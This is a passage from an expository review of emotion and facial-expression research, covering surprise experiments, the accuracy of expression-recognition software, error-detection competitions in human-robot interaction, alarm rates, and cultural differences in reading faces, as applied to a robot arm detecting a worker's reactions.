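More recent work on negative feelings supports the same conclusion. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, speakers on video calls reported the most anger in the condition designed to make them angry, but their faces expressed no more anger in that condition than in the others. They also expressed as much joy when angry as when joyful. In one of the datasets in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, what people said tended to predict their reports of anger, fear and sadness better than their facial movements did. The paper suggests that display rules may restrain the face more than they restrain language. If a worker swears at the robot arm, her words are probably a better sign of how she feels than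 her face is.

### Eight experiments on surprise

A robot has most reason to look for surprise, because an arm that moves unexpectedly causes it. Surprise is also convenient to study, since a researcher can produce it at a chosen moment without frightening or insulting anyone. Reisenzein, Bördgen and colleagues (2006) did this in eight experiments, reported in *Evidence for Strong Dissociation Between Emotion and Facial Displays*. Each time, they let students settle into a routine on a computer, broke the routine without warning and secretly filmed their faces. Coders looked for raised brows, widened eyes and a dropped jaw, and in the first experiment they counted even the slightest, briefest eyebrow raise.

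| Unexpected event | People filmed | Showed any part of the surprise face |
|---|---|---|
| Words or background on the screen changed | 57 | 3 (5%) |
| Computer seemed to break down during reading | 25 | 1 (4%) |
| Colour sequence broke its rule | 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Numbers and tones changed in a memory task | 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Tones came from a hidden loudspeaker | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Own photograph appeared among other people's | 23 | 2 (9%) |
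| Own photograph again, with electrodes on the face | 28 | 5 (18%) |
| Screen changed colour during mental arithmetic | 23 | 5 (22%) |

Only 25 of the 220 people (11 per cent) showed any part of the expression, and none showed all of it. Nearly all of the 25 made a single movement, usually raising their eyebrows.

Several measures suggest that the participants were surprised. Nearly all said that they were. They also took longer to respond and remembered less of what they were doing, and in the reading experiment everyone's pupils widened. Those who saw their own photograph rated it about 70 per cent as surprising as a highly surprising event from their own past. The evidence is weakest for the last experiment, in which the team failed to collect ratings and relied instead on the participants' slower, poorer arithmetic and on another study with the same set-up.

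Reisenzein and colleagues then tested explanations that a defender of Ekman's theory could offer for the missing expressions. Participants who were left alone showed no more surprise on their faces, which suggests that the others were not hiding it from the experimenter. Among people who rated their surprise at 7 or more out of 10, 12.6 per cent showed any facial sign of it, hardly more than in the whole group, so mild surprise does not explain the result either. A longer and more complicated event also made no difference.

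The movements might also have been too small to see, so the team placed electrodes over the muscle that raises the brows to detect electrical activity even without visible movement. In the second photograph experiment, the electrodes revealed only two more brow raises, and the muscle became less active in 15 of the 28 participants. The team suggests that the face may go still because surprise interrupts whatever a person is doing. Software that looks for raised brows would probably label such a face "neutral".

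Some evidence supports Darwin's idea that people raise their brows and open their eyes to see better, which would help most when they have to search for the cause of their surprise. When the tones came from the hidden loudspeaker, four of the seven people who looked towards it showed part of the surprise face, compared with one of the 13 who did not. In an older study of children, about half raised their brows when a buzzer went off in a clock hidden behind an object, but only about 5 per cent did so when the clock was in plain view. A worker may therefore be more likely to raise her brows at an arm that comes from behind her than at one she is already watching. In the loudspeaker test, 12 of the 20 participants turned towards the loudspeaker or the experimenter, more than twice as many as moved their faces in the predicted way.

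A rare sign can still be informative when it appears. In the first experiment, coders also watched two ordinary moments from each participant's recording, without knowing which clips showed the surprise. They found one raised brow in the ordinary clips, or about 1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent at the moment of surprise. But these percentages are based on four faces, and in two of the infant studies the team reviewed, surprise faces were as common in ordinary moments as after the surprising event.

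### What people believe their faces did

In four of the experiments, the researchers asked participants whether their surprise had shown, and between 77 and 100 per cent said yes. In the second photograph experiment, participants rated the strength of their expression at 86 out of 100 on average, but only 18 per cent had visibly moved their faces as predicted. People who believed they had raised their brows were no more likely to have done so than people who did not.

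Reisenzein and colleagues think people infer their own facial expressions instead of noticing them. People know they were surprised, believe that surprised people raise their brows, and conclude that they raised theirs. Each conclusion appears to confirm the belief. If this is right, a designer can't find out how well a robot reads faces by asking test users whether they looked surprised, and should distrust her own sense that surprise is easy to see.

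### A room that was not there before

The events in these experiments were small, and most fitted on a computer screen. In *Facial Expressions in Response to a Highly Surprising Event*, Schützwohl and Reisenzein (2012) wanted an event that filled the whole field of vision, where raising the brows and widening the eyes should help people see it. While sixty students listened to a Kafka story through soundproof headphones, two people built a small room outside the door, with bright green walls and a red office chair. When the students opened the door to leave, they found this room where the corridor had been. Some found it empty, some found a stranger in the chair, and others found a friend they had brought along, who looked at them solemnly and said nothing.

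The participants rated their surprise at 8.14 out of 10 on average, and all but one thought it had shown. Three of them (5 per cent) showed the full expression in the first four seconds, and another seven showed two parts of it. Depending on the group, between 21 and 33 per cent raised their brows or widened their eyes, which is more than in most of the earlier experiments. About 20 per cent lowered their brows instead.

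Company affected how often people smiled. By the main coder's count, 71 per cent smiled when they met a friend, 50 per cent when they were alone and 26 per cent when they met a stranger. Company had no detectable effect on how often people showed a surprised expression, although two theories predict a difference. If display rules had suppressed the expression, it should have been more common when people were alone, and if it were a signal to others, it should have been more common with a friend. However, with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

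Schützwohl and Reisenzein list conditions that nobody had yet tested, including an unexpected object that rushes towards the person until it fills their view. A robot arm swinging at someone's head would do that, so the laboratory rates may be too low for the case that matters most. The arm might also startle the person with a loud bang. Psychologists distinguish startle, a reflex-like response to a sudden, intense stimulus, from surprise. The students in the green room reported much less startle than surprise, so these experiments provide little evidence about how often people visibly flinch.

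### The seconds after a surprise

When a face reacts to something unexpected, much of the reaction comes late and is a response to what the event turned out to be. Noordewier and van Dijk (2018), in *Surprise*, showed people a series of pictures of buildings and then, without warning, a moving image of a puppy. The 52 people they analysed rated it 6 out of 7 for surprise. Two trained coders examined their faces for the eight seconds after the puppy appeared. Twenty-two people smiled, starting 4.6 seconds after it appeared on average. Nine lowered their brows, five raised the inner part of their brows, three widened their eyes and none dropped their jaw. Twenty-three made none of the movements the coders were looking for.

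The researchers also ran the videos through FaceReader, a commercial program that scores each frame for several emotions. Its surprise score did not rise. Its measure of how positive the face looked was clearly above the starting level only between six and eight seconds after the event.

In a second experiment, participants saw a series of neutral faces interrupted by a picture of either a woman in a pig-nose mask or a man with wounds on his face. They found the two pictures about equally surprising. Thirty-five of the 60 people who saw the mask smiled. Fourteen of the 52 who saw the wounds lowered their brows, on average three and a half seconds after the picture appeared.

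Noordewier and van Dijk argue that people first stop and try to make sense of an event, and only then react to whether it is good or bad. Their data support the later reaction better than the initial pause, because the faces changed so little at first. An arm moving at one metre per second would have travelled more than three metres before the average brow lowered. The worker's expression might then help the robot decide whether to repeat the movement, but it would come too late for the robot to stop the current one.

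### Posed and spontaneous faces

People who pose surprise for a photographer nearly always make the expression that the students in the green room seldom made. Posed and spontaneous expressions also depend partly on different nerve pathways. Dawel and colleagues describe patients with one kind of neurological damage who can smile on request but not spontaneously at something pleasant, and patients with another kind who can do the reverse. In most people the two systems work together, so a smile at a colleague may be partly felt and partly deliberate.

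Research has nevertheless relied heavily on posed faces. Dawel and colleagues found that two thirds of face perception studies in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 used pictures from just four sources, and nearly all of those pictures were posed. For some, the photographer told people which muscles to move without naming an emotion. Researchers cannot use such pictures to test whether an observer can tell what someone feels.

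Computer scientists have begun to move from posed faces to spontaneous ones. In *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases*, Kim, Bian and Krumhuber (2025) counted which kind recent articles on the basic emotions had used. In the psychology journal *Emotion*, 84 per cent of the articles used posed faces and 12 per cent used spontaneous ones. In *Transactions on Affective Computing*, slightly more articles used spontaneous faces than posed ones, though the sample was only 13 articles.

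A program trained on posed pictures learns how people depict an emotion when asked to. Its training examples are strong, complete expressions, so it may miss a slight lift of one brow. A more basic problem is that every posed picture of surprise shows a surprised-looking face, so the program cannot learn from these pictures that most people's faces change little when they are surprised.

Kim and colleagues reviewed 25 databases whose makers recorded people watching films, smelling unpleasant things, losing games or putting up with insults. Some also asked participants what they felt. One database, DynEmo, has recordings of 358 people and used defective software as one of its methods, which is about the closest any of the databases comes to testing reactions to a misbehaving robot. Several databases leave out anger or fear, probably because those emotions are hard to induce in a laboratory.

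### Software on spontaneous faces

Kim and colleagues report that human observers typically classify spontaneous expressions correctly 15 to 65 per cent of the time, and software 50 to 70 per cent. These ranges come from different studies, with different clips and choices of emotion, so they don't show that software is more accurate than people.

In a stricter test, *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (2026) ran AFFDEX, a widely used commercial program, on 250 clips from five databases of spontaneous expressions. The researchers drew ten clips per emotion from each database, half of them showing women, and left out anger because there were too few examples. AFFDEX matched the database's label in 34.4 per cent of the clips, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five emotions.

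| Emotion in the database | Clips AFFDEX labelled the same way |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 94% |
| Surprise | 24% |
| Disgust | 24% |
| Fear | 16% |
| Sadness | 14% |

The 94 per cent figure overstates how well AFFDEX recognises happiness, because the program also labelled 85 of the 200 clips of other emotions as happiness. Only 35.6 per cent of its happiness labels were correct. Its happiness score depends mostly on the lip corners rising (AU 12), and people smile for many reasons. In the surprise experiments, nearly everyone smiled when they unexpectedly saw their own photograph. A robot using this program could mistake a frightened worker's uneasy smile for a sign that all was well.

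The mix of emotions also strongly affects a program's overall score. If 60 per cent of the clips had shown happiness and 10 per cent had shown each of the other four emotions, the same program, with the same rate for each emotion, would have scored 64 per cent, well within the range that Kim and colleagues report.

Two features of the test probably made AFFDEX look worse than it is. The researchers averaged its scores over whole clips, some of them two minutes long, so a brief look of surprise could be lost in the average if the person mostly smiled. They also treated the databases' labels as correct, although most clips showed people watching films chosen to provoke a particular emotion. Someone who laughed at a film meant to disgust her may have been amused, in which case the program was right and the label was wrong.

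Posed training pictures can't be the main reason for the low scores, because AFFDEX was trained on a large collection of spontaneous faces. The scores may be low partly because AFFDEX largely follows the textbook patterns when it converts facial movements into emotions. A program trained directly on people's reports of their feelings could do better. When Cowen and colleagues tried roughly this, faces predicted at least 12 dimensions of feeling, but individuals differed enormously in what they felt. Newer models that interpret whole scenes can use more than the face, but Hong and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still matched onlookers' judgments better than people's own reports.

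Better software cannot detect an expression that a person does not make. A perfect detector of raised brows, widened eyes and dropped jaws would have picked out 25 of Reisenzein and colleagues' 220 participants. To find more of the others, it would have had to detect other signs, such as a pause in their work or a turn of the head towards the noise.

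## Detecting an unusual reaction without naming the emotion

The arm's designer could have the software report only that a worker's face has departed from normal, without naming an emotion. The arm would then slow down whether the worker looked startled, grimaced or burst out laughing. This fallback needs no list pairing facial movements with emotions, so the differences between existing lists no longer matter. Supporters of all the rival theories can accept that faces sometimes change when something unexpected happens. The fallback can also be tested better, because observers can check whether the arm dropped a box but can't independently check whether a worker felt afraid.

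The difficulty is to say what counts as normal, and then to find out what caused the departure from it.

### Rare for people, or rare for one person

A facial movement can be unusual because few people make it, or because this particular person seldom does. Suppose the software measures how far a worker's brows have risen, x. It can express that as a distance from an average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average brow height and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much brow height usually varies. If both come from recordings of many people, a worker who habitually raises her brows will score high all day, and one whose face moves little may never trigger an alarm. A robot meant to respond to changes needs μ and σ from each worker's own recordings, so that z is large only when she departs from her own habits.

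The recording's rough minimum length depends on how rare false alarms must be. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary ten-second windows will trigger an alarm, the designer would need a recording of the worker with about 150 windows and no alarms, which takes 25 minutes. For a limit of 0.2 per cent, the designer would need 1,500 windows, or just over four hours. Neighbouring windows resemble each other, so the recording actually needs to be longer.

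The more facial movements the software tracks, the more often at least one of them will be unusual. If it tracked 17 action units, and each independently passed its threshold in 1 per cent of windows, at least one would pass in about 16 per cent of windows (1 − 0.99¹⁷). Facial movements tend to occur together, which lowers the figure, but the designer still has to set the threshold for the whole face rather than for each movement separately.

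The baseline also has to cover the tasks the worker does. If the designer records her only while she folds boxes, her lowered brows will look abnormal when she struggles with a stiff screw.

Her normal behaviour will change as well. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks. Of the seven people who came back to use it, five stopped filming it, and three paid it less attention, for example by looking at their phones. Three reacted when an error they had seen before did not recur, one of them saying "oh it worked this time". Software could update the baseline continuously, but it would then miss gradual changes, such as a worker growing a little more anxious every day.

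Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that training on a person's own data helps, in *Why the face?*. They analysed recordings of 25 people watching short videos in which a robot or a person failed at something, or nothing went wrong. Using OpenFace measurements from an ordinary camera, their best program correctly identified whether someone it had not been trained on was watching a failure 60.6 per cent of the time. Always answering "no failure" would have scored about 58 per cent. A program trained on 5 per cent of one person's data, or about 15 seconds, scored 78.8 per cent on the rest of that person's data.

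That improvement is probably larger than a baseline would achieve at work. Parreira and colleagues picked the training moments at random from a single session. Many test moments therefore came within a second or so of a training moment, and the program may partly have learned how someone sat during a particular video. The program also learned from labelled examples of that person reacting to failures, which a recording of ordinary work would not contain. They did not test whether the improvement lasted until the next day.

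### A dropped box of pasta

Most research on this fallback tries to detect a robot's mistakes from the reactions of people nearby. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) had 23 people teach a robot arm to unpack two boxes of pasta from a crate. The researchers had programmed the arm to drop the second box regardless of the teaching. Software measured 17 facial action units three times a second, and a small neural network classified whether each moment looked like a reaction to an error. The program raised an alarm if enough moments within 3.67 seconds were classified as reactions.

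The team tested the network on each of 19 participants after training it on the other 18. It detected the drop every time, with a typical delay of 3.25 seconds, and raised 0.61 false alarms per trial. The team assessed the other four participants separately. Two had shown no visible reaction, and the network missed the error. The other two had reacted strongly even when the arm was only picking something up, and the network raised two false alarms for each of them.

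Five new people then watched the arm sort pipes and make mostly different kinds of mistakes. The program missed 27 per cent of the errors, raised 0.40 false alarms per trial and typically took about six seconds to detect an error. Personal data again helped a little, as training the program on one trial from each person cut the delay by 0.74 seconds.

The trials were so short that a few false alarms in each add up to many per hour. The recordings total 25 minutes for the first group and 23 for the second, giving roughly 34 and 15 false alarms an hour. People who had worked beside the arm for months would probably react less often than these newcomers.

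In every false alarm, the program correctly detected that a face had changed, but the person was reacting to something else the robot did, such as putting an object in the right place. Stiber and colleagues conclude that the program needs context to distinguish these reactions from reactions to errors. They also found that 16 of the 17 action units differed in strength between errors and other moments. The exception was AU 4, the lowering of the brows, so a scowl may not be a useful sign that the robot has made an error.

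### Competitions to detect robot errors

ERR@HRI is a series of competitions in which organisers release recordings of people reacting to robots and teams build programs to detect the robots' errors. The organisers test the programs on people who are not in the training data. They also publish results for their own simple baseline model, which has performed poorly in all three editions.

Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (2024), in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*, used recordings of 23 employees who talked to a robot well-being coach over four weeks. They scored programs by macro F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms and gives errors and error-free moments equal weight. Guessing scores about 0.5 or a little less. The baseline model scored 0.54 for robot mistakes, 0.57 for users' awkwardness and 0.42 for either, which the paper calls slightly above chance. Its accuracy for robot mistakes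 was 71 per cent, lower than the 83 per cent that a program would get by never reporting a mistake, because mistakes took up only 17 per cent of the test recordings.

The 2025 edition used conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. It gave teams data on the words spoken, as well as the kinds of face and voice measurements included in the 2024 edition. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025), the baseline model detected 39.5 per cent of robot errors and raised 163 false alarms in 20 conversations. It also detected 29 per cent of the moments when users interrupted the robot to correct it, with 97 false alarms. The published scores imply that about 17 per cent of the alarms for robot errors were correct, and about 8 per cent of those for interruptions. Accuracy for interruptions was still 97 per cent, because they were so rare.

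The latest results come from the *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026). In one track, programs had to tell from a webcam video whether someone was watching a failure. The baseline model's macro F1 on nine unseen people was 0.502, no better than guessing. The clips also showed people watching failures 87 per cent of the time, whereas a working robot succeeds far more often than it fails.

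The other track is more relevant to safety, because a robot would benefit most from a warning before anything goes wrong. People watched videos that stopped just before the outcome and said whether they expected it to be good or bad. The programs had to predict each person's answer from about two seconds of video of their face. Given one clip of a person who expected a good outcome and one of a person who expected a bad outcome, the baseline model would rank the two correctly 56 per cent of the time. Three teams entered the 2026 competition and each beat the baseline model in at least one track, but Parreira and colleagues do not give the teams' scores.

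### Gaze during a puzzle

Gaze may also change when a robot makes a mistake. In *Gazing at Failure*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2025) had people take turns with a robot called Tiago placing the pieces of a tangram, a puzzle made of flat shapes. The robot failed once in each of four puzzles. It either stood still for 15 seconds while holding a piece, or put a piece in the wrong place and corrected it after a pause. When it stood still, people shifted their gaze more and looked more at the robot. When it misplaced a piece, their gaze moved between objects in a more predictable order, particularly late in the puzzle.

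Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal trained programs on these gaze patterns in a second paper, *Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks* (2025). They used eye-tracking recordings from 26 people, each time training on 25 and testing on the one left out. The programs distinguished a standstill from normal operation with about 90 per cent accuracy, and a misplaced piece from normal operation with about 80 per cent, using the first five seconds of a failure.

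For those tests, the researchers had marked where each failure began, which a working robot cannot do. When the programs instead checked a moving window of three, five or ten seconds, the best accuracy fell to about 60 per cent. Each person saw 12 successful placements and two failures of each type. In those proportions, a program that never reported a failure would be right 86 per cent of the time, so even 90 per cent is only a small improvement. The robot's controller could also detect a 15-second standstill from its own motors.

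Tabatabaei and colleagues report accuracy and the share of failures detected, because they consider a missed failure the critical mistake. They do not report the false-positive rate, which is how often a program raises an alarm when nothing has gone wrong. The program that detected the most failures had an accuracy below 50 per cent, so it must have raised many false alarms.

### False alarms in one shift

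The false-positive rate matters so much because surprising events are rare during a shift. Suppose the software divides an eight-hour shift into 2,880 windows of ten seconds, and something surprising happens in 1 per cent of them, or about 29. Suppose also that the worker's face shows a detectable sign in 15 per cent of the surprising windows and 2 per cent of the others. The 15 per cent is in line with the surprise experiments, but the 1 and 2 per cent are invented. The software would then raise about 4 true alarms and 57 false ones, so only 7 per cent of its alarms would be true, and it would miss 85 per cent of the surprising windows.

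The table shows how the result changes with a better detector, or with a second signal such as the voice. It assumes that the second signal is exactly as good as the face and that the two vary independently.

| Alarm rule | True alarms per shift | False alarms per shift | Alarms that are true | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, sign in 2% of ordinary windows | 4.3 | 57 | 7% | 85% |
| Face, sign in 0.2% of ordinary windows | 4.3 | 5.7 | 43% | 85% |
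| Face and voice together | 0.6 | 1.1 | 36% | 98% |
| Face or voice | 8.0 | 113 | 7% | 72% |

Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold makes the alarms six times as trustworthy, but the robot still misses just as many events.

The hypothetical 2 per cent rate would produce about seven false alarms an hour, fewer than either group produced in the pasta and pipe experiments. A designer needs the actual rate for the specific workplace, measured over many hours of uneventful work, but studies seldom report it. Most record short sessions in which the researchers make the robot fail on purpose, so they include little uneventful work.

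The effect of the false alarms depends on how the arm responds. If it slows for two seconds each time, 57 false alarms add up to about two minutes of slower movement a shift. If it stops until someone presses a button, the worker will soon want to switch the system off.

### Timing, context and other signals

A sneeze will look unusual against any baseline, and a good joke or an upsetting phone message can change a face more than a robot does. The software can try to rule out such causes by checking what the robot was doing at the time. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a system that ignored any reaction unless the robot arm was moving or had moved in the previous three seconds. If a reaction passed this check, the arm paused and asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person said nothing was wrong,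 the software temporarily became less sensitive to their facial movements.

Fourteen people used the system for an assembly task and a packing task, and none of them had contributed training data. Facial movements or spoken reactions revealed 38.5 per cent of the errors in assembly and 53.8 per cent in packing before anyone reported them. People had to report the rest. Facial movements alone revealed about 23 per cent of all errors in assembly and 46 per cent in packing. The system detected errors about two seconds sooner than one that relied entirely on reports, which another 14 people used. In packing, though, the new system detected errors no faster from reactions than from reports, so much of the gain there came from people reporting errors sooner. Stiber and colleagues suggest that the robot's questions encouraged this, but they do not say how often it asked when nothing was wrong.

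The movement check helps most when the arm is usually still. If the arm moved in a quarter of the windows, and false signs were unrelated to its movement, the check would cut the 57 false alarms to about 14. It would remove almost none of them if the arm moved all day. The check also cannot filter out reactions to a correct movement, which caused all the false alarms in the pasta and pipe experiments.

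A three-second limit can also discard real reactions. When the arm dropped the pasta, people's faces changed after half a second on average. People at the coffee robot took 18.8 seconds on average to react to an error, although the times varied widely. They were free to look at their phones or talk to friends, as workers sometimes do. Even when people react fast, the software needs a few seconds of facial data before it raises an alarm, and by then it is usually too late to stop the current movement.

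The coffee robot provides the best evidence on which signals are worth adding. Its 49 users made 39 visits and experienced 43 errors, and they reacted visibly or audibly to all but one of the errors.

| Behaviour | During errors (% of errors) | At other times (% of visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60 | 62 |
| Leaning in | 47 | 41 |
| Talking | 49 | 54 |
| Shocked expression | 23 | 3 |
| Grimacing | 21 | 0 |
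| Freezing | 14 | 0 |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44 | 0 |

Smiling, talking and leaning in are almost no use for detecting whether the robot has made an error. Shocked faces and grimaces look much more useful. Shocked faces appeared in 3 per cent of visits, and since a visit lasted over five minutes on average, they would appear in far fewer than 3 per cent of ten-second windows. This is the most encouraging result for the fallback, but it is based on few errors. The human coders also analysed the errors separately from the rest of each visit, so they knew when something had gone wrong, which may have affected which expressions they called shocked. Software that judged the faces alone would not have that information.

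A camera could detect freezing and reaching in to help from posture and movement, even with a poor view of the face. Both reactions appeared only during errors. However, freezing was uncommon, and people mostly reach in to help when a robot has failed at its task, which does not necessarily make it dangerous.

People's words can be much more specific than their expressions, but people say more that is useful when they are in groups. In groups, they said something informative, such as what had gone wrong, for 96 per cent of the errors, compared with 15 per cent when alone. A microphone would therefore add a good deal of information when two colleagues share a bench with the arm, but little when one person works there alone.

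### When the face stays calm

People often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. For *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), Janssens, De Bock and colleagues recorded 240 conversations about recipes between 40 people and Furhat, a robot with a humanlike face. The robot sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant comments, or gave too much or too little information. After each exchange, users pressed a button to report whether they thought the robot had made a mistake.

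Programs that analysed the users' faces barely beat chance on people left out of the training data. The same approach could recognise confusion in short internet clips of people with exaggerated expressions, so the method could work when the signs were strong. Human raters who watched the conversations found only about half of the mistakes. Janssens and colleagues conclude that users often do not communicate to the robot that they have noticed a mistake. The button may have contributed, since people who can report an error by pressing it have less reason to frown. The users were also talking about a recipe, which is far less alarming than standing beside a moving arm.

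A calm face is even weaker evidence of safety than these conversations suggest, because all the detectors depend on someone noticing the problem. A worker with her back to the arm does not react as it swings towards her, so her face looks normal by any baseline. If the robot treated the absence of an alarm as permission to speed up, it would move faster when she was in most danger.

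## Differences between cultures and between individuals

A worker who is frightened by the robot's arm may still look calm to its software, because the software learned what fright looks like from people who show more on their faces, whether because of their culture or as individuals. Culture can also mislead the software through the labels used to train it. The robot films how people move their faces, but the labels usually record how viewers judged faces in pictures or videos, and viewers from different cultures do not always agree.

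### How people move their faces

The 2026 review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* covers 21 studies, most of them on spontaneous expressions. It concludes that people in different cultures make largely similar spontaneous expressions but differ in how strongly and how often they make them.

Some of the clearest evidence of similarity between cultures comes from babies. Researchers held down the arms of 11-month-olds from European American, Chinese and Japanese families, or showed them a growling gorilla, and found no major differences between the groups. But one report from this research also found no clear relationship between the babies' emotions and specific facial configurations. Evidently, people's faces can move in similar ways across cultures without showing which emotion they feel.

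Among adults, cultures differ in how often people lower their brows (AU 4), a movement that matters to the robot arm. When 740,984 people in 12 countries watched advertisements, those in individualist countries, where people put more weight on self-expression, lowered their brows more often. Cultures can also differ in how people's expressions change in company. In an early experiment, Japanese and American students watched stressful films. With a high-status experimenter in the room, the Japanese students masked their feelings by smiling, while the Americans' expressions stayed the same. If workers also mask their feelings beside a robot, their fear may be hardest to see when a supervisor is watching.

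The review argues that people share a first reaction and that culture mostly affects what they do next. Athletes at the Athens Olympics looked similar just after winning or losing, wherever they came from. Within a few seconds, those from collectivist countries, which place more value on social harmony, masked their emotions more than the others did. This would help a robot, which most needs to read the first second of a reaction. However, two of the three studies behind the claim examined the same 84 athletes, and they used photographs of the kind the Spanish judo researchers criticised as unsystematic. Surprised people's faces also tend to change little in the first few seconds.

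Cultures differ more when people act emotions out than when they express them spontaneously. A study in five countries found shared core movements for 22 emotions, but also 104 local "accents", such as an open-mouthed pucker for positive emotions in India and a lowered head for negative ones in China. Japanese adults showed the textbook expressions more clearly when they copied a photograph than when they responded to a described situation. Training software on actors may therefore teach it cultural differences that are much smaller when people are not acting.

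Nationality and ancestry are poor guides to a person's culture. Three-year-old Chinese girls adopted by American families showed more disgust than girls growing up in China. Within France, children from the Riviera were better than Parisian children at making facial expressions on request.

### How viewers read the same movements

The lists that pair action units with emotions are also claims about what viewers see in a face. Snoek, Jack and colleagues (2023) tested these claims for seven published lists in *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions*. Sixty Western and 60 East Asian viewers each watched 2,400 animated faces that made random combinations of movements. They labelled each face with one of six emotions, or chose "do not know" if they saw none of the six.

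To turn a list into predictions, the team wrote each emotion as a row of ones and zeros, **m**, with a one for every action unit it includes. They wrote each animation as a row of intensities, **s**, and calculated how closely the two rows matched:

similarity = (**s** · **m**) / (|**s**| |**m**|)

Suppose a list assigns AUs 4, 5, 7 and 23 to anger, and an animation shows AUs 4, 7 and 17 at full strength. They share two movements, so the similarity is 2 / (√3 × √4), or 0.58. The animation shares no movements with happiness (AUs 6 and 12), so that similarity is zero. The team converted the six similarities into probabilities and compared these with the viewers' choices.

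The score is the chance that a list gives a higher probability of fear, for example, to a face the viewer called afraid than to one the viewer called something else. Guessing scores 0.5. The lists averaged 0.68, with 0.76 for surprise and only 0.57 for fear. No fixed list could have scored much above 0.88 on average, because viewers often gave different labels to the same movements.

The lists predicted East Asian viewers' choices less well than Western viewers' for disgust, fear and surprise, but better for happiness. To find out why, Snoek and colleagues removed one action unit at a time and recalculated the scores separately for each culture. They then built "culture-accented" lists by adding the action units whose removal had lowered the score and dropping those whose removal had raised it. On new viewers and new animations, the typical gain in score ranged from 0.05 for surprise to 0.12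 for anger, and the difference between the cultures was no longer statistically significant.

The improvement is real but easy to overrate. Part of it probably comes from combining the best features of seven lists, which would help in any culture, although the accented lists beat a shared improved list for most emotions. The final test also had fewer viewers than the first, so it could have missed a small remaining gap. Most importantly, the faces did not come from people feeling the emotions. A culture-accented list helps software predict what an East Asian onlooker would call a face, but the experiment does not show whether it also helps software judge what an East Asian worker feels.

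Viewers judge how strong an emotion is as well as which emotion it is, and an expression can convey one across cultures without the other. *Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information* (Chen, Messinger and colleagues, 2024) used similar animations to model both judgements, then tested whether a program trained on one culture's faces could classify the other's. The program detected that anger was intense but did not reliably identify it as anger. It identified happiness, surprise and sadness but not their intensity. It generally classified fear and disgust poorly. For East Asian viewers, wide eyes and a gaping mouth made surprise, fear and anger look more intense, so these movements may indicate the strength of a reaction better than which emotion it is.

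### The gasping face in the Trobriand Islands

People in the Trobriand Islands, off Papua New Guinea, have little contact with Western media. Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, showed 72 young islanders photographs of six posed faces. Half matched the faces to emotion words, and the other half matched them to social intentions. When asked for the angry person, 56 per cent of the first group pointed to the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers use to represent fear, and 6 per cent pointed to the scowl. When asked for the person making a threat, 69 per cent of the second group chose the gasping face.

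The team then asked 58 Trobriand and 58 Spanish adolescents which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78 per cent chose the gasping face. The Spaniards most often chose the scowl (47 per cent).

The gasping face was also the islanders' most common choice for fear, at 39 per cent, so threat had not simply replaced fear as its meaning. Crivelli and colleagues suspect that this has more to do with the breadth of emotion words in the local language, Kilivila, than with the face. It seems at least as likely that the face can go with either fear or threat, and that people use the situation to decide which. The threat reading is less strange given how other primates behave. According to *Revisiting Darwin's comparisons between human and non-human primate facial signals*, several species threaten opponents with raised brows, raised upper eyelids and an open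 mouth. Those movements account for four of the seven action units in the 1983 proposal for fear.

In the reply closest to a defence of universal expressions, *Reply to Crivelli et al*, Kret and Straffon (2018) broadly accept the conclusion but object that the photographs do not show a gasp. In a gasp, the corners of the mouth are relaxed and the teeth mostly hidden, whereas the people in the photographs pull the corners back and show their teeth. Bared teeth are a menacing sign in art from many places, including Greek Gorgons, the Egyptian god Bes and the gargoyles on medieval churches. On this account, the Trobrianders recognised a threat display that people know almost everywhere.

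That makes the islanders less exceptional, but it doesn't explain why Spaniards mostly chose the scowl over the same bared teeth. Kret and Straffon also point out that standard picture sets label both kinds of face as "fear", so a program trained on them would learn a mixture of the two.

A better defence of basic emotion theory is that the experiments tested how Trobrianders read faces, and people who take a gasping face for a threat might still make that face when frightened. Settling this would require film of frightened Trobrianders.

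### Disputes over method

The wider disagreement is partly about how much agreement the theory needs. In *Reading emotions from faces in two indigenous societies*, Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues asked children and adolescents to point to the person who felt a given emotion.

| Group | Chose the smile for happiness | Chose the predicted face for other emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Trobriand Islands | 58% | 7–46% |
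| Matemo Island, Mozambique | 56% | 22–53% |

Spanish children chose the predicted face in 83 to 100 per cent of trials. An earlier study in Burkina Faso found 47.5 per cent agreement overall, including 84 per cent for happiness and 30 per cent for fear. Guessing would have produced 12.5 per cent. Universalists can cite the overall figure as nearly four times chance, but critics can answer that it is well below the 70 to 90 per cent that Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner once suggested the theory should predict.

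People can beat chance without recognising a specific emotion. Suppose someone choosing among six emotion words can tell only that a face looks unpleasant and agitated. They can narrow the choice to fear, anger and disgust, so a guess would be right a third of the time instead of a sixth. The Burkina Faso results for fear and anger, 30 and 33 per cent, are close to a third, although the participants there had more than six options.

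The procedure also matters. All the Trobrianders in the gasping-face experiment chose the smile for happiness, compared with 58 per cent in the other study. Each child in that other study answered about only one emotion, and so could not choose by elimination. Those children were also slightly younger on average.

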